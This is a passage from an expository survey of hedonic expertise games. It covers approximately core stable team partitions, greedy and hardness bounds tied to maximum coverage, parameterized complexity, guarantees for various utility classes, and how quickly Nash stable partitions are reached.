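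The factor in brackets is 0.75 for pairs and about 0.704 for teams of three. It falls as κ grows but stays above 1 − 1/e. If fewer than κ agents remain, the greedy method puts them all in one team, which is the best they can do when the utility is monotone.

By the lemma, repeating this until everyone has a team gives a (1 − 1/e)-approximately core stable partition, meaning that no group can leave and raise every member's utility by a factor of more than about 1.58. For pairs, the limit is 4/3.

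In the running example with κ = 2, the greedy method starts with A, who is worth 4 alone. B and C would each add 1, and D would add nothing. If the method picks B, the first team is {A,B}, worth 5, and C and D form the second team, worth 4. The best pair is {B,C}, worth 6, so the first team is worth 5/6 of the maximum, and {C,D} is the best team that C and D can form. By the lemma, the partition {A,B}, {C,D} is therefore 5/6-approximately core stable, which agrees with the earlier direct check. This is better than the general bound of 0.75.

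It is possible to show that the result is this good without knowing the best pair. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof show that no team is worth more than U(G_t) plus the κ largest marginal contributions that agents could make to G_t. After A has joined, the two largest contributions are both 1, so no pair is worth more than 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The greedy team is worth 5, which is at least 5/6 of the best pair's worth. The greedy method has already computed the numbers needed for this bound, and in a particular game the bound may guarantee a ratio much higher than 0.632.

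In other games, the greedy method may achieve only the general bound. Suppose agent P has skills 1 to 4, agent Q has skills 5 to 8, and agent R has skills 1, 2, 5 and 6, again with κ = 2. Each agent is worth 4 alone, so the greedy method may start with R. Adding either P or Q brings the team's value to 6, while {P,Q} would cover all 8 skills. If R pairs with P, then P has utility 6 and Q has utility 4. Forming {P,Q} would raise P's utility by a factor of 4/3 and Q's by a factor of 2, so the partition is 0.75-approximately core stable but not for any larger factor.

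The bound fails without submodularity, although only step 2 uses it. Suppose again that a team covering k skills is worth 2^k − 1 instead of k. In the running example, the greedy method still forms {A,B}, which is worth 31, while {B,C} is worth 63. The ratio is about 0.49, well below 0.75. The core stable partitions are the same as before, but the greedy partition is much further from stable by this measure.

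### The limit at 1 − 1/e

For large teams, no polynomial-time algorithm can beat this simple method unless P = NP. The proof uses a classic problem called maximum coverage, in which one must choose k sets from a given collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. For example, an advertiser who can pay k users of a social network may want to reach as many of their contacts as possible (Fischer, Künnemann and Redzic, 2026, *Conditionally Tight Algorithms for Maximum k-Coverage and Partial k-Dominating Set*).

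*Hedonic Expertise Games* translates this problem into a game. Each element becomes a skill, each set becomes an agent who has exactly the skills in that set, and k becomes the size cap. A team's joint utility is the number of elements its members' sets cover. Finding a best team when agents either have a skill or lack it is therefore the same problem as maximum coverage. The running example is the translation of the sets {1,2,3,4}, {1,2,5}, {3,4,6} and {1}, with k = 2.

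Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to approximate maximum coverage by a factor better than 1 − 1/e. In *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More*, Guruswami, Lin and colleagues (2024) state the problem as distinguishing instances where some k sets cover every element from instances where no k sets cover more than a fraction 1 − 1/e + ε of the elements. This is NP-hard for every ε > 0.

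If a polynomial-time algorithm could always find a (1 − 1/e + 2ε)-approximately core stable partition, we could run it on the game built from a collection of sets with m elements in total. If some k sets cover all the elements, the best team is worth m, so by the lemma the partition contains a team worth at least (1 − 1/e + 2ε)m. If no k sets cover more than (1 − 1/e + ε)m elements, no team can be worth that much. We could therefore tell the two cases apart by checking the value of the best team in the partition, and P would equal NP.

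That would overturn what most computer scientists believe, as Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, an article on whether AI might soon settle P versus NP. The question was still open when they wrote the article in late November.

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore improve on the greedy guarantee for expertise games in general. This holds even when all skill levels are 0 or 1, because the hard games already have that form. Other classes of joint utility can be easier or harder.

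Letting blocking coalitions form until none is left does not avoid this limit, because each may be hard to find and there may be very many.

### Checking a partition that somebody proposes

Recognizing a core stable partition can also be hard. *Hedonic Expertise Games* proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a given partition is core stable unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

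The published proof treats finding a core stable partition as a local search problem. A partition's neighbours are the partitions that result when a blocking coalition leaves, and every such move raises the sorted list of utilities from the existence proof. According to the proof, if stability were easy to check, this search problem would belong to PLS. But the problem is NP-hard, and no problem in PLS can be NP-hard unless NP = coNP. The difficulty is that membership in PLS requires an algorithm that produces a better neighbour, and a yes-or-no test of stability might not produce one.

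A more direct argument avoids the difficulty and shows that if we could check core stability in polynomial time, then NP = coNP. The set cover problem is to decide whether some k sets in a collection cover all m elements. If the answer is yes, the k sets are a short proof. Under this assumption, a no answer would also have a short proof, namely a core stable partition of the corresponding game, which always exists. We could check that the partition is stable, conclude from the lemma with α = 1 that its best team is a best team overall, and check that this team covers fewer than m elements. Every problem in NP reduces to set cover, so a no answer to any of them would have a short proof, which is what NP = coNP means.

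The argument still works if the sceptic needs a hint to check stability, as long as the hint is short. So unless NP = coNP, some core stable partitions have no short proof that they are stable.

Core stability is hard to check in other hedonic games too. In *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games*, Rothe and Schlotter (2025) study games in which agents also care how their friends value their coalitions. They prove that checking whether a given partition is core stable is coNP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in coNP, in four variants of these games. A polynomial-time check for any of these variants would therefore imply P = NP.

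We can still estimate how stable a partition is. Suppose all utilities are positive. For each utility level v in the partition, let best(v) be the highest value of any coalition made up only of agents with utility at most v. A coalition whose best-off member currently has utility v can give that member at most best(v). The partition is therefore α-approximately core stable exactly when α is at most v/best(v) for every level v.

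In the partition {A,B}, {C,D}, the levels are 5 and 4. All four agents have a level of at most 5, and the best team they can form is worth 6, so the ratio is 5/6. Only C and D have a level of at most 4, and the best team they can form is worth 4, so the ratio is 1. The smaller ratio is 5/6, which matches the value found earlier.

An exact answer requires at most n searches for a best team. Replacing each search with the greedy method gives an answer in polynomial time, but the greedy value may be as low as 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) of best(v), so the resulting ratio may be too high. Multiplying the ratio by 1 − 1/e gives a level of stability that the partition is guaranteed to have. In the example, the greedy values are 5 and 4, both ratios are 1, and the sharper factor for pairs guarantees a level of at least 0.75. The true level is 5/6, which lies between this bound and the greedy ratio of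 1.

### Small teams

These hardness results all require a cap κ that grows with the number of agents n. If κ is a fixed number such as 3, there are at most about n^κ teams, and a computer can evaluate them all in polynomial time. For a monotone utility, it only needs to evaluate the full teams, sort them from best to worst, and go down the list, forming each team whose members are all still free. Any remaining agents form the last team. The resulting partition is exactly core stable, whether or not the utility is submodular.

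The table gives the number of full teams that 100 agents could form and the share of the best team's value that the greedy method guarantees. The greedy method needs 5,050 queries in every row.

| Size cap κ | Full teams | Greedy guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 0.672 |
| 10 | about 17 trillion | 0.651 |

Approximation is unnecessary for pairs, since trying every pair takes slightly fewer queries than the greedy method. For teams of three, exact search is easy if each query is fast, but not if each query requires training a machine-learning model. For teams of ten, exact search is infeasible.

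In the running time n^κ, the power of n grows with κ. A more useful running time would be f(κ)·n^c, where f is any computable function and c does not depend on κ. A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. For example, if the running time were 2^κ·n², 100 agents in teams of ten would take about 10 million steps instead of 17 trillion.

Finding an exactly core stable partition probably has no fixed-parameter algorithm with k as the parameter. The problem is at least as hard as maximum coverage, because a core stable partition always contains a best team. *FPT Approximations for Connected Maximum Coverage* (2026) and Fischer and colleagues both report that maximum coverage is W[2]-hard when k is the parameter. W[2] is a class of problems that plays much the same role for fixed-parameter algorithms as NP does for polynomial-time algorithms. A fixed-parameter algorithm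 for any W[2]-hard problem would give one for every problem in the class, which few researchers expect.

Accepting a very small loss does not help either. *On Equivalence of Parameterized Inapproximability of k-Median, k-Max-Coverage, and 2-CSP* (2024) describes a hardness result for collections in which some k sets cover everything. For a certain function F, finding k sets that cover a fraction 1 − 1/F(k) is hard for W[1], a smaller class whose hardest problems researchers also believe have no fixed-parameter algorithms. By the lemma, finding a (1 − 1/F(κ))-approximately core stable partition is also W[1]-hard.

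The difficulty at a fixed level between 0.632 and 1, such as 0.7, is less clear. Until recently there was strong evidence against a fixed-parameter algorithm for such levels. *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage* (2019) proved, under a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis, that beating 1 − 1/e takes time close to that of trying every team. Guruswami and colleagues later proved a weaker bound using only the exponential time hypothesis itself. This hypothesis holds that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, with n variables in time 2^o(n), meaning time that grows more slowly than every exponential function of n.

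The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that refutes it, and OpenAI announced a refutation at about the same time, in October 2026. Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that every lower bound that depends on the hypothesis is no longer justified. He also calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is no faster than trying every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

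The refutation removes the main reason to think that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists for 0.7-approximate core stability, but it does not provide one or make it any easier to form teams in practice. The W[1] and W[2] results and Feige's theorem still hold because they do not depend on the hypothesis.

Faster algorithms exist when agents' skills have limited overlap. Fischer and colleagues analyse how the time needed to solve maximum coverage exactly depends on the number of skills and how many agents share each one. With about √n skills, each shared by at most about n^(1/3) agents, their algorithm takes roughly the square root of the time needed to try every team. By the lemma, applying the algorithm repeatedly gives an exactly core stable partition.

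If each skill belongs to at most two agents, a much simpler method finds a nearly optimal team. *A Survey on Approximation in Parameterized Complexity* (2020) explains that it is enough to search the 2κ/ε agents with the most skills, because some team of these agents comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the best. An agent picked at random from such a large group is unlikely to share many skills with her few teammates, so substituting her for an agent from outside the group lowers the team's utility only slightly. For teams of five and ε = 0.1, the group has 100 agents, and the search covers about 75 million teams whether the game has a thousand agents or a million. Repeating the search until everyone has a team gives a partition that is about 0.91-approximately core stable.

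*Satisfiability to Coverage in Presence of Fairness, Matroid, and Global Constraints* (2024) reports a similar result for collections in which no d sets have d elements in common. In these games, many agents can have the same skill, but no d agents can share the same d skills. For any fixed d and ε, a fixed-parameter algorithm finds a team within a factor of 1 + ε of the best, but its running time grows quickly with both d and κ.

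## Which classes of joint utility allow better or worse guarantees?

By the lemma in the previous section, we can reach a factor α for core stability in polynomial time if and only if we can reach it for finding a best team. This holds for every class of utilities that is closed under removing agents, so the best factor depends on which joint utilities the game allows.

### Utilities for which the greedy method is exact

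The simplest joint utility is additive. Each agent i has a fixed value a_i, and a team is worth the sum of its members' values, as in a sales team with a common target. The best team consists of the κ agents with the highest values. Sorting the agents by value and cutting the list into blocks of κ therefore gives an exactly core stable partition.

The same is possible for a much larger class, which economists call gross substitutes. Soma and Yoshida (2017), in *A New Approximation Guarantee for Monotone Submodular Function Maximization via Discrete Convexity*, call it M♮-concave and define it by an exchange rule. For any two teams X and Y and any agent i in X but not in Y, i can move from X to Y, either alone or in exchange for some agent j in Y but not in X, without lowering U(X) + U(Y).

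One example of a weighted matroid rank function is the value of a team with positions to fill. Each agent has an ability and a list of positions she could hold, and each position takes one person. The team is worth the highest total ability of members who can hold different positions at the same time. In general, a matroid marks some sets of agents as independent, subject to two conditions. Every subset of an independent set is independent, and given any larger independent set, some member of it can be added to the smaller one while keeping it independent. The weighted rank of a team is the greatest total weight of an independent set inside it. An expertise game with a single skill also has a weighted matroid rank utility, since it amounts to one position that anyone can hold.

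For gross substitutes, adding the most useful agent at each step gives a best team of every size. To see why, suppose X is a best team of size k. Among the best teams of size k + 1, let Y be one that shares the most members with X, and pick an agent i in Y but not in X. The exchange rule leaves two cases.

- **Agent i moves to X alone.** Y without i has k members, so it is worth at most U(X). The sum has not fallen, so X ∪ {i} is worth at least U(Y) and is a best team of size k + 1.
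- **Agent i changes places with some j in X.** X still has k members after the exchange, so it is worth no more than before. Y must then be worth at least as much as before, which makes it a best team that shares more members with X. We chose Y so that no such team exists.

Adding some single agent to X therefore gives a best team of size k + 1, and the greedy method finds such a team. So if the utility is monotone, repeating the method until everyone has a team gives an exactly core stable partition.

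The running example lies outside the class because it violates the exchange rule. The teams {B,C} and {A} are worth 6 + 4 = 10 together, but the total falls to 3 + 5 = 8 if B moves to A's team, and to 5 + 3 = 8 if A and B swap places. This violation allows the greedy method to start with A and miss {B,C}.

### Skills that at most two agents have

Suppose each client of a consulting firm is known to two partners, and a team can serve a client if it includes at least one of those partners. The partners are the vertices of a graph and the clients are its edges, weighted by what each client pays. A team is worth the total weight of the edges that touch it. *Hedonic Expertise Games* calls these hedonic vertex cover games and finds a 3/4-approximately core stable partition in polynomial time, using a 1999 algorithm for covering edges with a limited number of vertices.

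*A Note on Max k-Vertex Cover* (Manurangsi, 2018) improves this factor to 0.92 for the same covering problem. It keeps only the vertices with the most edge weight and then applies an algorithm based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization. The result allows loops, which are edges with only one endpoint. The link requires loops because when a partner leaves the pool, her clients remain available to the other partners who know them, so each of those edges becomes a loop. By the link, we can find a partition from which no group can leave and raise every member's utility by more than about 9%, compared with a third under the older factor.

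There is almost no room left for improvement. Austrin and Stanković (2019), in *Global Cardinality Constraints Make Approximating Some Max-2-CSPs Harder*, showed that beating a ratio of about 0.929 is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It states that distinguishing almost fully solvable puzzles from almost completely unsolvable ones is NP-hard. OpenAI released a proof of it in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*, so the 0.929 limit now depends only on P ≠ NP. The limit is lowest when a team can hold about 36.5% of the agents.

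Better guarantees are possible when the graph is bipartite, for example when each client knows one engineer and one salesperson. *A polynomial time approximation schema for MAX k-VERTEX COVER in bipartite graphs* (2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for every fixed approximation factor below 1. This also works with loops, because we can replace each loop with an edge to a new dummy vertex on the other side. If the algorithm picks a dummy, we can swap it for its only neighbour, which covers at least as much.

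### What a table of skills can express

Expertise games have exactly the same joint utilities as weighted coverage, in which each agent owns some items, each item has a weight, and a team is worth the total weight of the items that at least one member owns.

If the different positive levels that agents have in a skill are t₁ < t₂ < … < t_m, and t₀ = 0, the skill becomes m items. Item j has weight t_j − t_{j−1} and belongs to every agent whose level is at least t_j. For example, if agents speak a language at levels 1, 3 and 4, the items have weights 1, 2 and 1. A team whose best speaker is at level 3 owns the first two items and gets 1 + 2 = 3. The weights of the items a team owns always add up to its best level. Conversely, each item becomes a skill in which its owners have a level equal to its weight and everyone else has level 0. Neither translation makes the description much longer, since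 a skill has at most n different levels.

Not every monotone submodular utility has this form. In a coverage game, the weight of the items that agents 1, 2 and 3 all own is

U({1}) + U({2}) + U({3}) − U({1,2}) − U({1,3}) − U({2,3}) + U({1,2,3}),

which cannot be negative. Now take four agents, κ = 3 and U(C) = min(|C|, 2), for a job that two people can do and a third cannot speed up. This utility is monotone and submodular, but the expression equals 3 − 6 + 2 = −1. No table of skills can produce these numbers.

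For every joint utility that strictly rises with each new member, some expertise game ranks all coalitions in the same order and so has the same stable partitions. This game has one skill for each non-empty set T of agents. Only the members of T have that skill, all at the same level w_T, so a coalition C lacks it exactly when no member of T is in C. If R is the set of agents outside C, the levels of the skills C lacks therefore add up to g(R), the sum of w_T over all non-empty subsets T of R.

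We now choose the levels so that worse teams miss more. We number the distinct values of U from highest to lowest, starting at 0 for the coalition of all agents, and let r(R) be the number assigned to the value of the coalition of everyone outside R. To get g(R) = 2^(n·r(R)) for every non-empty R, we set w_R to this target minus the levels already assigned to smaller sets inside R. Because U rises strictly, each of those sets has a lower number, so its level is at most 2^(n·(r(R)−1)). There are fewer than 2^n such sets, so their levels add up to less than the target and w_R is positive. The table may need 2^n − 1 skills with enormous levels, which makes it useless for computation, but it shows that limiting a game to skills restricts the size of the differences between teams far more than their order.

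For approximation, even that restriction doesn't help, because the limit of 1 − 1/e already applies to expertise games.

### Diminishing returns, and how steeply they diminish

*Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward, 2013) cites a result by Nemhauser and Wolsey that, for monotone submodular utilities in general, no algorithm can beat 1 − 1/e with polynomially many value queries. This limit holds however long the algorithm computes between queries, so it does not depend on P ≠ NP.

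The 1 − 1/e factor also holds under some rules about who may be on a team. For example, if a team may include at most two people from each department, the allowed teams are the independent sets of a matroid. The simple greedy method then guarantees only 1/2, but more elaborate methods achieve 1 − 1/e. *A Poisson Process for Submodular Maximization* (Ganz Rozenman, Kulik and colleagues, 2026) does so with a random process that makes few single-member swaps. The link applies unchanged to games with such rules, as long as every agent may also be alone.

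Many utilities are far from the worst case, and curvature is the standard way to measure how far. It compares what each agent adds to everyone else with what she is worth alone:

c = 1 − min over i of [U(N) − U(N \ {i})] / U({i}).

An additive utility has c = 0, because each agent adds her full solo value to any team. If some agent adds nothing to the rest, c = 1. The running example has c = 1, since B, C and D cover all of A's skills. If each of the four agents also had a personal skill at level 4 that nobody else has, A would be worth 8 alone and add 4 to the others, a ratio of 1/2. The ratios for B, C and D would be 5/7, 5/7 and 4/5, so A's ratio is the smallest and c = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

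Conforti and Cornuéjols proved in 1984 that the greedy method guarantees a factor of (1 − e^(−c))/c, which is about 0.787 for c = 1/2. Sviridenko and colleagues improved this to 1 − c/e, up to an arbitrarily small loss, or about 0.816 for the same c. They also proved that no algorithm with polynomially many value queries can do better, even when the only constraint is a size cap.

The reason for the new factor is easy to see from a formula in *Chasing Submodular Objectives, and Submodular Maximization via Cutting Planes* (2025). For c > 0 it splits the utility into two parts,

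U(C) = c·g(C) + (1 − c)·ℓ(C),

where ℓ(C) is the sum of the members' solo utilities and g is another monotone submodular function that never exceeds U. The algorithm of Sviridenko and colleagues finds a team that does as well as the best team C* on the additive part and loses at most a fraction 1/e on the other part. The total loss is at most (c/e)·g(C*), and so at most (c/e)·U(C*).

Removing agents never raises the curvature, because each remaining agent adds at least as much to a smaller group. The link therefore gives a (1 − c/e)-approximately core stable partition. Curvature can be hard to determine in practice because its definition uses the value of the group of all n agents. This value can be calculated from a table of skills, but if teams must be observed at work to be valued, it may be impossible to value a group larger than the cap.

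The guarantee based on curvature can also be much too low. Soma and Yoshida give the example U(C) = √|C|. With 100 agents, the last one adds only about 0.05, so c is about 0.95 and the guarantee is 0.65, even though every full team is optimal and the greedy method therefore always finds a best team. They instead measure how far U is from gross substitutes rather than from additive utilities. If U = g + h, where g is monotone submodular, h is in the gross substitutes class and h(C) ≥ (1 − γ)·U(C) for every C, they obtain a factor of 1 − γ/e, again up to an arbitrarily small loss. For the square root, γ = 0. Their method needs value queries to both g and h, and a good split may be hard to find.

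### When a new member can do harm

If U is submodular but not monotone, the greedy method can fail badly. Suppose a team of n ordinary agents is worth n, but any team that includes agent P is worth 2, even if she is alone. An agent's contribution never increases as the team grows, so U is submodular. The greedy method picks P first, and then no other agent adds anything. With κ = 10, it ends with a team worth 2, although ten ordinary agents would be worth 10.

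Costs are a common reason for such harm. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, studies teams of AI agents in which each member has an activation cost and extra members can duplicate or contradict each other's work. In his simulations with eight candidates, a rule that kept adding the most useful agent until its contribution no longer covered its cost achieved 99.5% of the best possible utility with about two agents on average, compared with 38.8% when all eight were activated. He proves no guarantee for this rule, and the example with P shows how it can fail.

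Without a size cap, the best factor is 1/2, which the double greedy algorithm achieves. It starts with an empty team and a team of all agents. For each agent in turn, it randomly either adds her to the first team or removes her from the second, with odds that depend on the gain from each move. After one pass, the two teams are the same. Like the other results for non-monotone utilities, this one requires that no coalition has a negative value. Eslami adds a correction for cases where costs make some values negative.

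With a cap, the best known factor had been 0.401 since 2024. *Geometry-Dependent Online and Offline Approximation for Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization* (Aggarwal and Lu, 2026) raised it to 4/9, and *A (2√3-3)-Approximation for Online and Offline Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization* (Aggarwal and Du, 2026) then raised it to 2√3 − 3, or about 0.4641. Aggarwal and Lu also proved that no algorithm with polynomially many value queries can exceed about 0.4704, so the remaining gap is less than 0.01.

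These algorithms first give each agent a probability of being on the team, then turn the probabilities into a team. Aggarwal and Du shrink every probability before the second step, so no agent joins with a probability above about 0.54. In the example, P would stay out at least 46% of the time.

Larger caps make the problem easier. Let ζ = κ/n be the share of agents that one team can hold. For ζ below 1/2, Aggarwal and Lu guarantee

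1/2 − (1 − 2ζ)² / [2(3 − 2ζ)²],

and they reach 1/2 once a team can hold half of the agents. This formula gives 0.48 when a team can hold a quarter of them, and it beats 0.4641 as soon as ζ exceeds about 0.134. It doesn't contradict the limit of 0.4704, because the hardest examples have a cap that is tiny compared with n. As teams form and leave the pool, ζ rises, so the guarantee for later teams can only improve.

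The link requires each team to be nearly best, but these algorithms reach their factors only on average over their random choices. Running the algorithm many times for each team and keeping the best result makes failure very unlikely and lowers the factor by an arbitrarily small amount. *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (2026) gives an algorithm that uses no randomness, but its guaranteed factor is lower.

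Agents may also arrive one at a time. Aggarwal (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization under a Cardinality Constraint*, considers a single team that can change only a bounded number of members at each arrival. The best factor then falls to 1/4, even if the planner knows in advance who will arrive. This result does not extend directly to a partition, because one change to the top team can displace agents in every later team.

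### Beyond diminishing returns

A utility is fractionally subadditive if it is the maximum of several additive utilities. For example, suppose a theatre company can stage one of several plays, and each agent has a fixed value for each play. The company's utility is the sum of its members' values for the play that makes this sum largest. Every monotone submodular utility is fractionally subadditive, but some fractionally subadditive utilities are not submodular, because a third member can add more than a second. Subadditive utilities form a broader class, which only requires that U(C ∪ D) ≤ U(C) + U(D).

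A simple method guarantees a factor of about 1/√n for any monotone subadditive utility. If κ is at most √n, take the agent with the highest solo utility. The best team is worth at most the sum of its members' solo utilities, so this agent alone is worth at least 1/κ as much. If κ is larger, split the agents into ⌈n/κ⌉ teams of at most κ. Their utilities sum to at least U(N), which is at least the utility of the best team, so one of them is worth at least 1/⌈n/κ⌉ as much as the best team.

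Value queries cannot do much better, even for fractionally subadditive utilities. Let κ = √n, and let T be a secret crew of √n agents chosen at random. A company can stage three kinds of show:

- a solo show, worth L, where L is a small power of n;
- a revue, to which every member adds 2/√n;
- a play that only the crew knows, to which each crew member adds 1.

The crew's play is worth √n if all of T is present. A company C chosen without knowing T contains |C|/√n crew members on average. The revue is worth twice that average, and in a small company the solo show is worth more than the few crew members included by chance. The answer to a query therefore almost never depends on T. After polynomially many queries, an algorithm still cannot identify the crew, and every company of at most √n agents it can choose is almost certainly worth only L, which is a tiny fraction of √n for large n.

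A stronger kind of query, the demand query, allows better guarantees. The algorithm sets a price for each agent and receives a coalition that maximizes U minus the total price of its members, regardless of the cap. One such query at a price of 1/2 per agent reveals the secret crew, since T is worth √n and costs only half of that. Badanidiyuru, Dobzinski and Oren (2012) proved in *Optimization with Demand Oracles* that polynomially many demand queries give a factor of 1/2 for subadditive utilities and that no larger factor is possible. For monotone submodular utilities, demand queries raise the factor from 0.632 to 8/9.

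Answering these queries, however, is NP-hard for a table of skills. If every skill has a value of 2 and every agent has a price of 1, adding an agent who covers a missing skill always gains more value than the agent's price. The answer is therefore a smallest team that covers every skill, and finding one solves the set cover problem.

### Increasing returns

Suppose instead that members become more useful as their team grows. For example, a team's utility could be the number of pairs of members who have worked together before, which is the number of edges inside the team in the graph of past collaborations. This utility is monotone. It is also supermodular, meaning that an agent adds at least as much by joining a larger team as by joining a smaller one contained in it.

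Finding the best team of κ agents is then the densest k-subgraph problem. The number of edges inside a team plus the number that touch it always equals its members' total number of connections, so this problem is in a sense the reverse of edge covering. We can approximate edge covering within a factor of 0.92, but nobody knows how to approximate the densest k-subgraph within any constant factor. Bhaskara and colleagues' 2010 algorithm guarantees only about 1/n^(1/4) of the optimum.

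The problem's hardness is less certain than it was. Austrin and Stanković cite a proof that rules out even approximation factors that shrink almost as fast as a power of n, but it assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is false. They also cite a proof that rules out every constant factor, assuming the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis. That hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture, but the converse is not known, so the proof of the conjecture does not establish the hypothesis.

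For supermodular utilities in general, value queries give no guarantee. Let a secret team T of κ ≥ 2 agents be worth 1, every other team of at most κ agents be worth 0, and any larger group C be worth 2(|C| − κ). This utility is monotone and supermodular, and only a query about T itself reveals anything about T. For 30 agents and κ = 10, T is one of about 30 million teams. Any α-approximately core stable partition must contain T, however small α is, because its members would otherwise have 0 and leave to get 1. Arbitrary joint utilities can be no worse than this, so supermodularity alone does not improve the guarantee.

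Good guarantees are still possible when increasing returns are mild. If teammates never raise an agent's contribution by more than a quarter, the κ agents with the highest solo utilities form a team worth at least 0.8 times the best. Sviridenko and colleagues prove a more general version. If each agent's marginal contribution to any team is at least 1 − c times its marginal contribution to any other, a simple algorithm finds a team worth at least 1 − c times the best. This holds for any monotone utility, submodular or not.

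### The guarantees side by side

*Hedonic Expertise Games* states three of the entries below as results about core stability: the factor and the limit for expertise games, and the older factor of 3/4 for edge covering. The other entries come from applying the link to results about single teams. Some algorithms achieve their factors only up to an arbitrarily small loss. Limits marked "queries" apply to algorithms that make polynomially many value queries.

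| Joint utility, with a size cap unless stated | Best factor α | Limit | Status for core stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | From the link |
| Monotone gross substitutes, including weighted matroid rank | 1 | 1 | From the link |
| Edge covering | 0.92 | 0.929, if P ≠ NP | 3/4 published; 0.92 and the limit from the link |
| Expertise games (weighted coverage) | 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 | 1 − 1/e, if P ≠ NP | Both published |
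| Monotone submodular with curvature c | 1 − c/e | 1 − c/e, queries | From the link |
| Monotone submodular | 1 − 1/e | 1 − 1/e, queries | From the link |
| Submodular, no cap | 1/2 | 1/2, queries | From the link |
| Submodular | 0.4641 | 0.4704, queries | From the link |
| Monotone subadditive or fractionally subadditive | about 1/√n | about 1/√n, queries | From the link |
| Monotone supermodular, or arbitrary | none | none, queries | From the link |

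## How quickly can partitions be found that no single agent wants to leave?

A single agent has few options, so checking whether a partition is Nash stable takes at most one value query for each pair of agent and destination, whereas checking core stability can be hard. Finding a Nash stable partition is also easier than finding a core stable one, though part of the reason is not much of an argument for Nash stability.

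### Full teams leave nowhere to go

If the cap κ divides the number of agents n, the agents can form n/κ full teams. No team then has room for a newcomer, and with a monotone utility no agent gains by leaving to be alone, so every such partition is Nash stable. A planner could find one by filling the teams at random, without any value queries.

Nash stability is a weak requirement in this case, since agents stay where they are only because every other team is full. *Hedonic Games with Fixed-Size Coalitions* studies games in which all teams have prescribed sizes and defines stability by swaps, in which two agents exchange places. It gives three versions, which differ in how they measure the pair's happiness. In the running example with κ = 2, swapping B and D in {A,B}, {C,D} raises B's utility from 5 to 6 and leaves D's at 4. The swap fails if both agents must gain, but succeeds if only their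 combined utility must rise.

If κ does not divide n, at least one team must have room. Let q = ⌊n/κ⌋, and let r be the remainder, so that n = qκ + r. The agents can form q full teams and one leftover team L with r members. The members of L cannot join any other team because the others are full. The partition is therefore Nash stable exactly when no member of a full team wants to join L:

U(L ∪ {i}) ≤ U(T) for every full team T and every agent i in T.

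### Following the first agent to move

Even if this condition fails and agent i leaves a full team T for L, agents who keep making profitable moves must eventually stop, because each move raises the sorted list of utilities, as shown earlier. But this limits the number of moves only to the number of possible lists, which is about 47 trillion for 30 agents and 21 possible utility values. *Hedonic Expertise Games* leaves open how long the process can take when agents move in any order.

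The difficulty is that i's move leaves two teams with room, L ∪ {i} and T without i. Members of other full teams may then take these places and open up new ones elsewhere. The paper avoids this with a rule called imitative better response, in which i's former teammates follow her:

1. Find an agent i who would gain by moving from her team T to a team L that has room, and let her move.
2. Let other members of T join L one at a time, until L is full or T is empty.
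3. Repeat from step 1 until no agent would gain by moving.

Each teammate j who follows i also gains. She leaves a team worth at most U(T), because T has only lost members, and joins one worth at least U(L ∪ {i}), because L has only gained members since i arrived. Agent i moved because U(L ∪ {i}) > U(T), so the team j joins is worth more than the one she leaves.

Suppose κ = 3 and the agents are A, B and D from the running example and a fourth agent, E, who has no skills. They start in the partition {B,D,E}, {A}. B joins A, which raises her utility from 3 to 5, and D follows. The team is then full, so E is left alone.

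| Partition | A | B | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {B,D,E}, {A} | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| {A,B}, {D,E} | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| {A,B,D}, {E} | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

The last partition is Nash stable. E would like to join the others but there is no room, and none of them would gain by joining her or being alone.

The result can depend on who moves first. If E joins A and D follows, the partition becomes {A,D,E}, {B}, and the value of the full team rises from 3 to 4. A then raises her utility to 5 by joining B, and if D follows her, the agents again reach {A,B,D}, {E}, where the full team is worth 5.

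### Why this takes few moves

Suppose the agents start in q full teams of κ agents each and one leftover team L of r agents. In each round, κ − r agents move from a full team T to L. L becomes a full team, and the r agents who remain in T become the new leftover team. There are still q full teams, but the new one is worth strictly more than the one it replaced.

We can therefore think of q places for full teams, each with a value that never falls. If U takes d different values, the value in each place can rise at most d − 1 times. There are at most q(d − 1) rounds of κ − r moves each, so the total number of moves is at most

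q · (d − 1) · (κ − r) < n · (d − 1).

In an expertise game with m skills and whole-number levels from 0 to β, a team's utility is a whole number between 0 and βm, so the number of moves is less than n·β·m. If β is constant, the number of moves grows at most in proportion to the number of agents times the number of skills, which is the bound in *Hedonic Expertise Games*. For example, 30 agents in teams of at most four form seven full teams and a leftover team of two. With 20 skills that each agent either has or lacks, they need at most 7 · 20 · 2 = 280 moves.

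The agents can also start from a partition with several unfilled teams. A round in which the first agent leaves an unfilled team reduces the number of unfilled teams by at least one, and a round in which she leaves a full team keeps it the same. There are therefore fewer than n rounds of the first type, each with fewer than κ moves. Even if everyone starts alone, these rounds add fewer than nκ moves to the bound.

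### Fewer values, or larger gains

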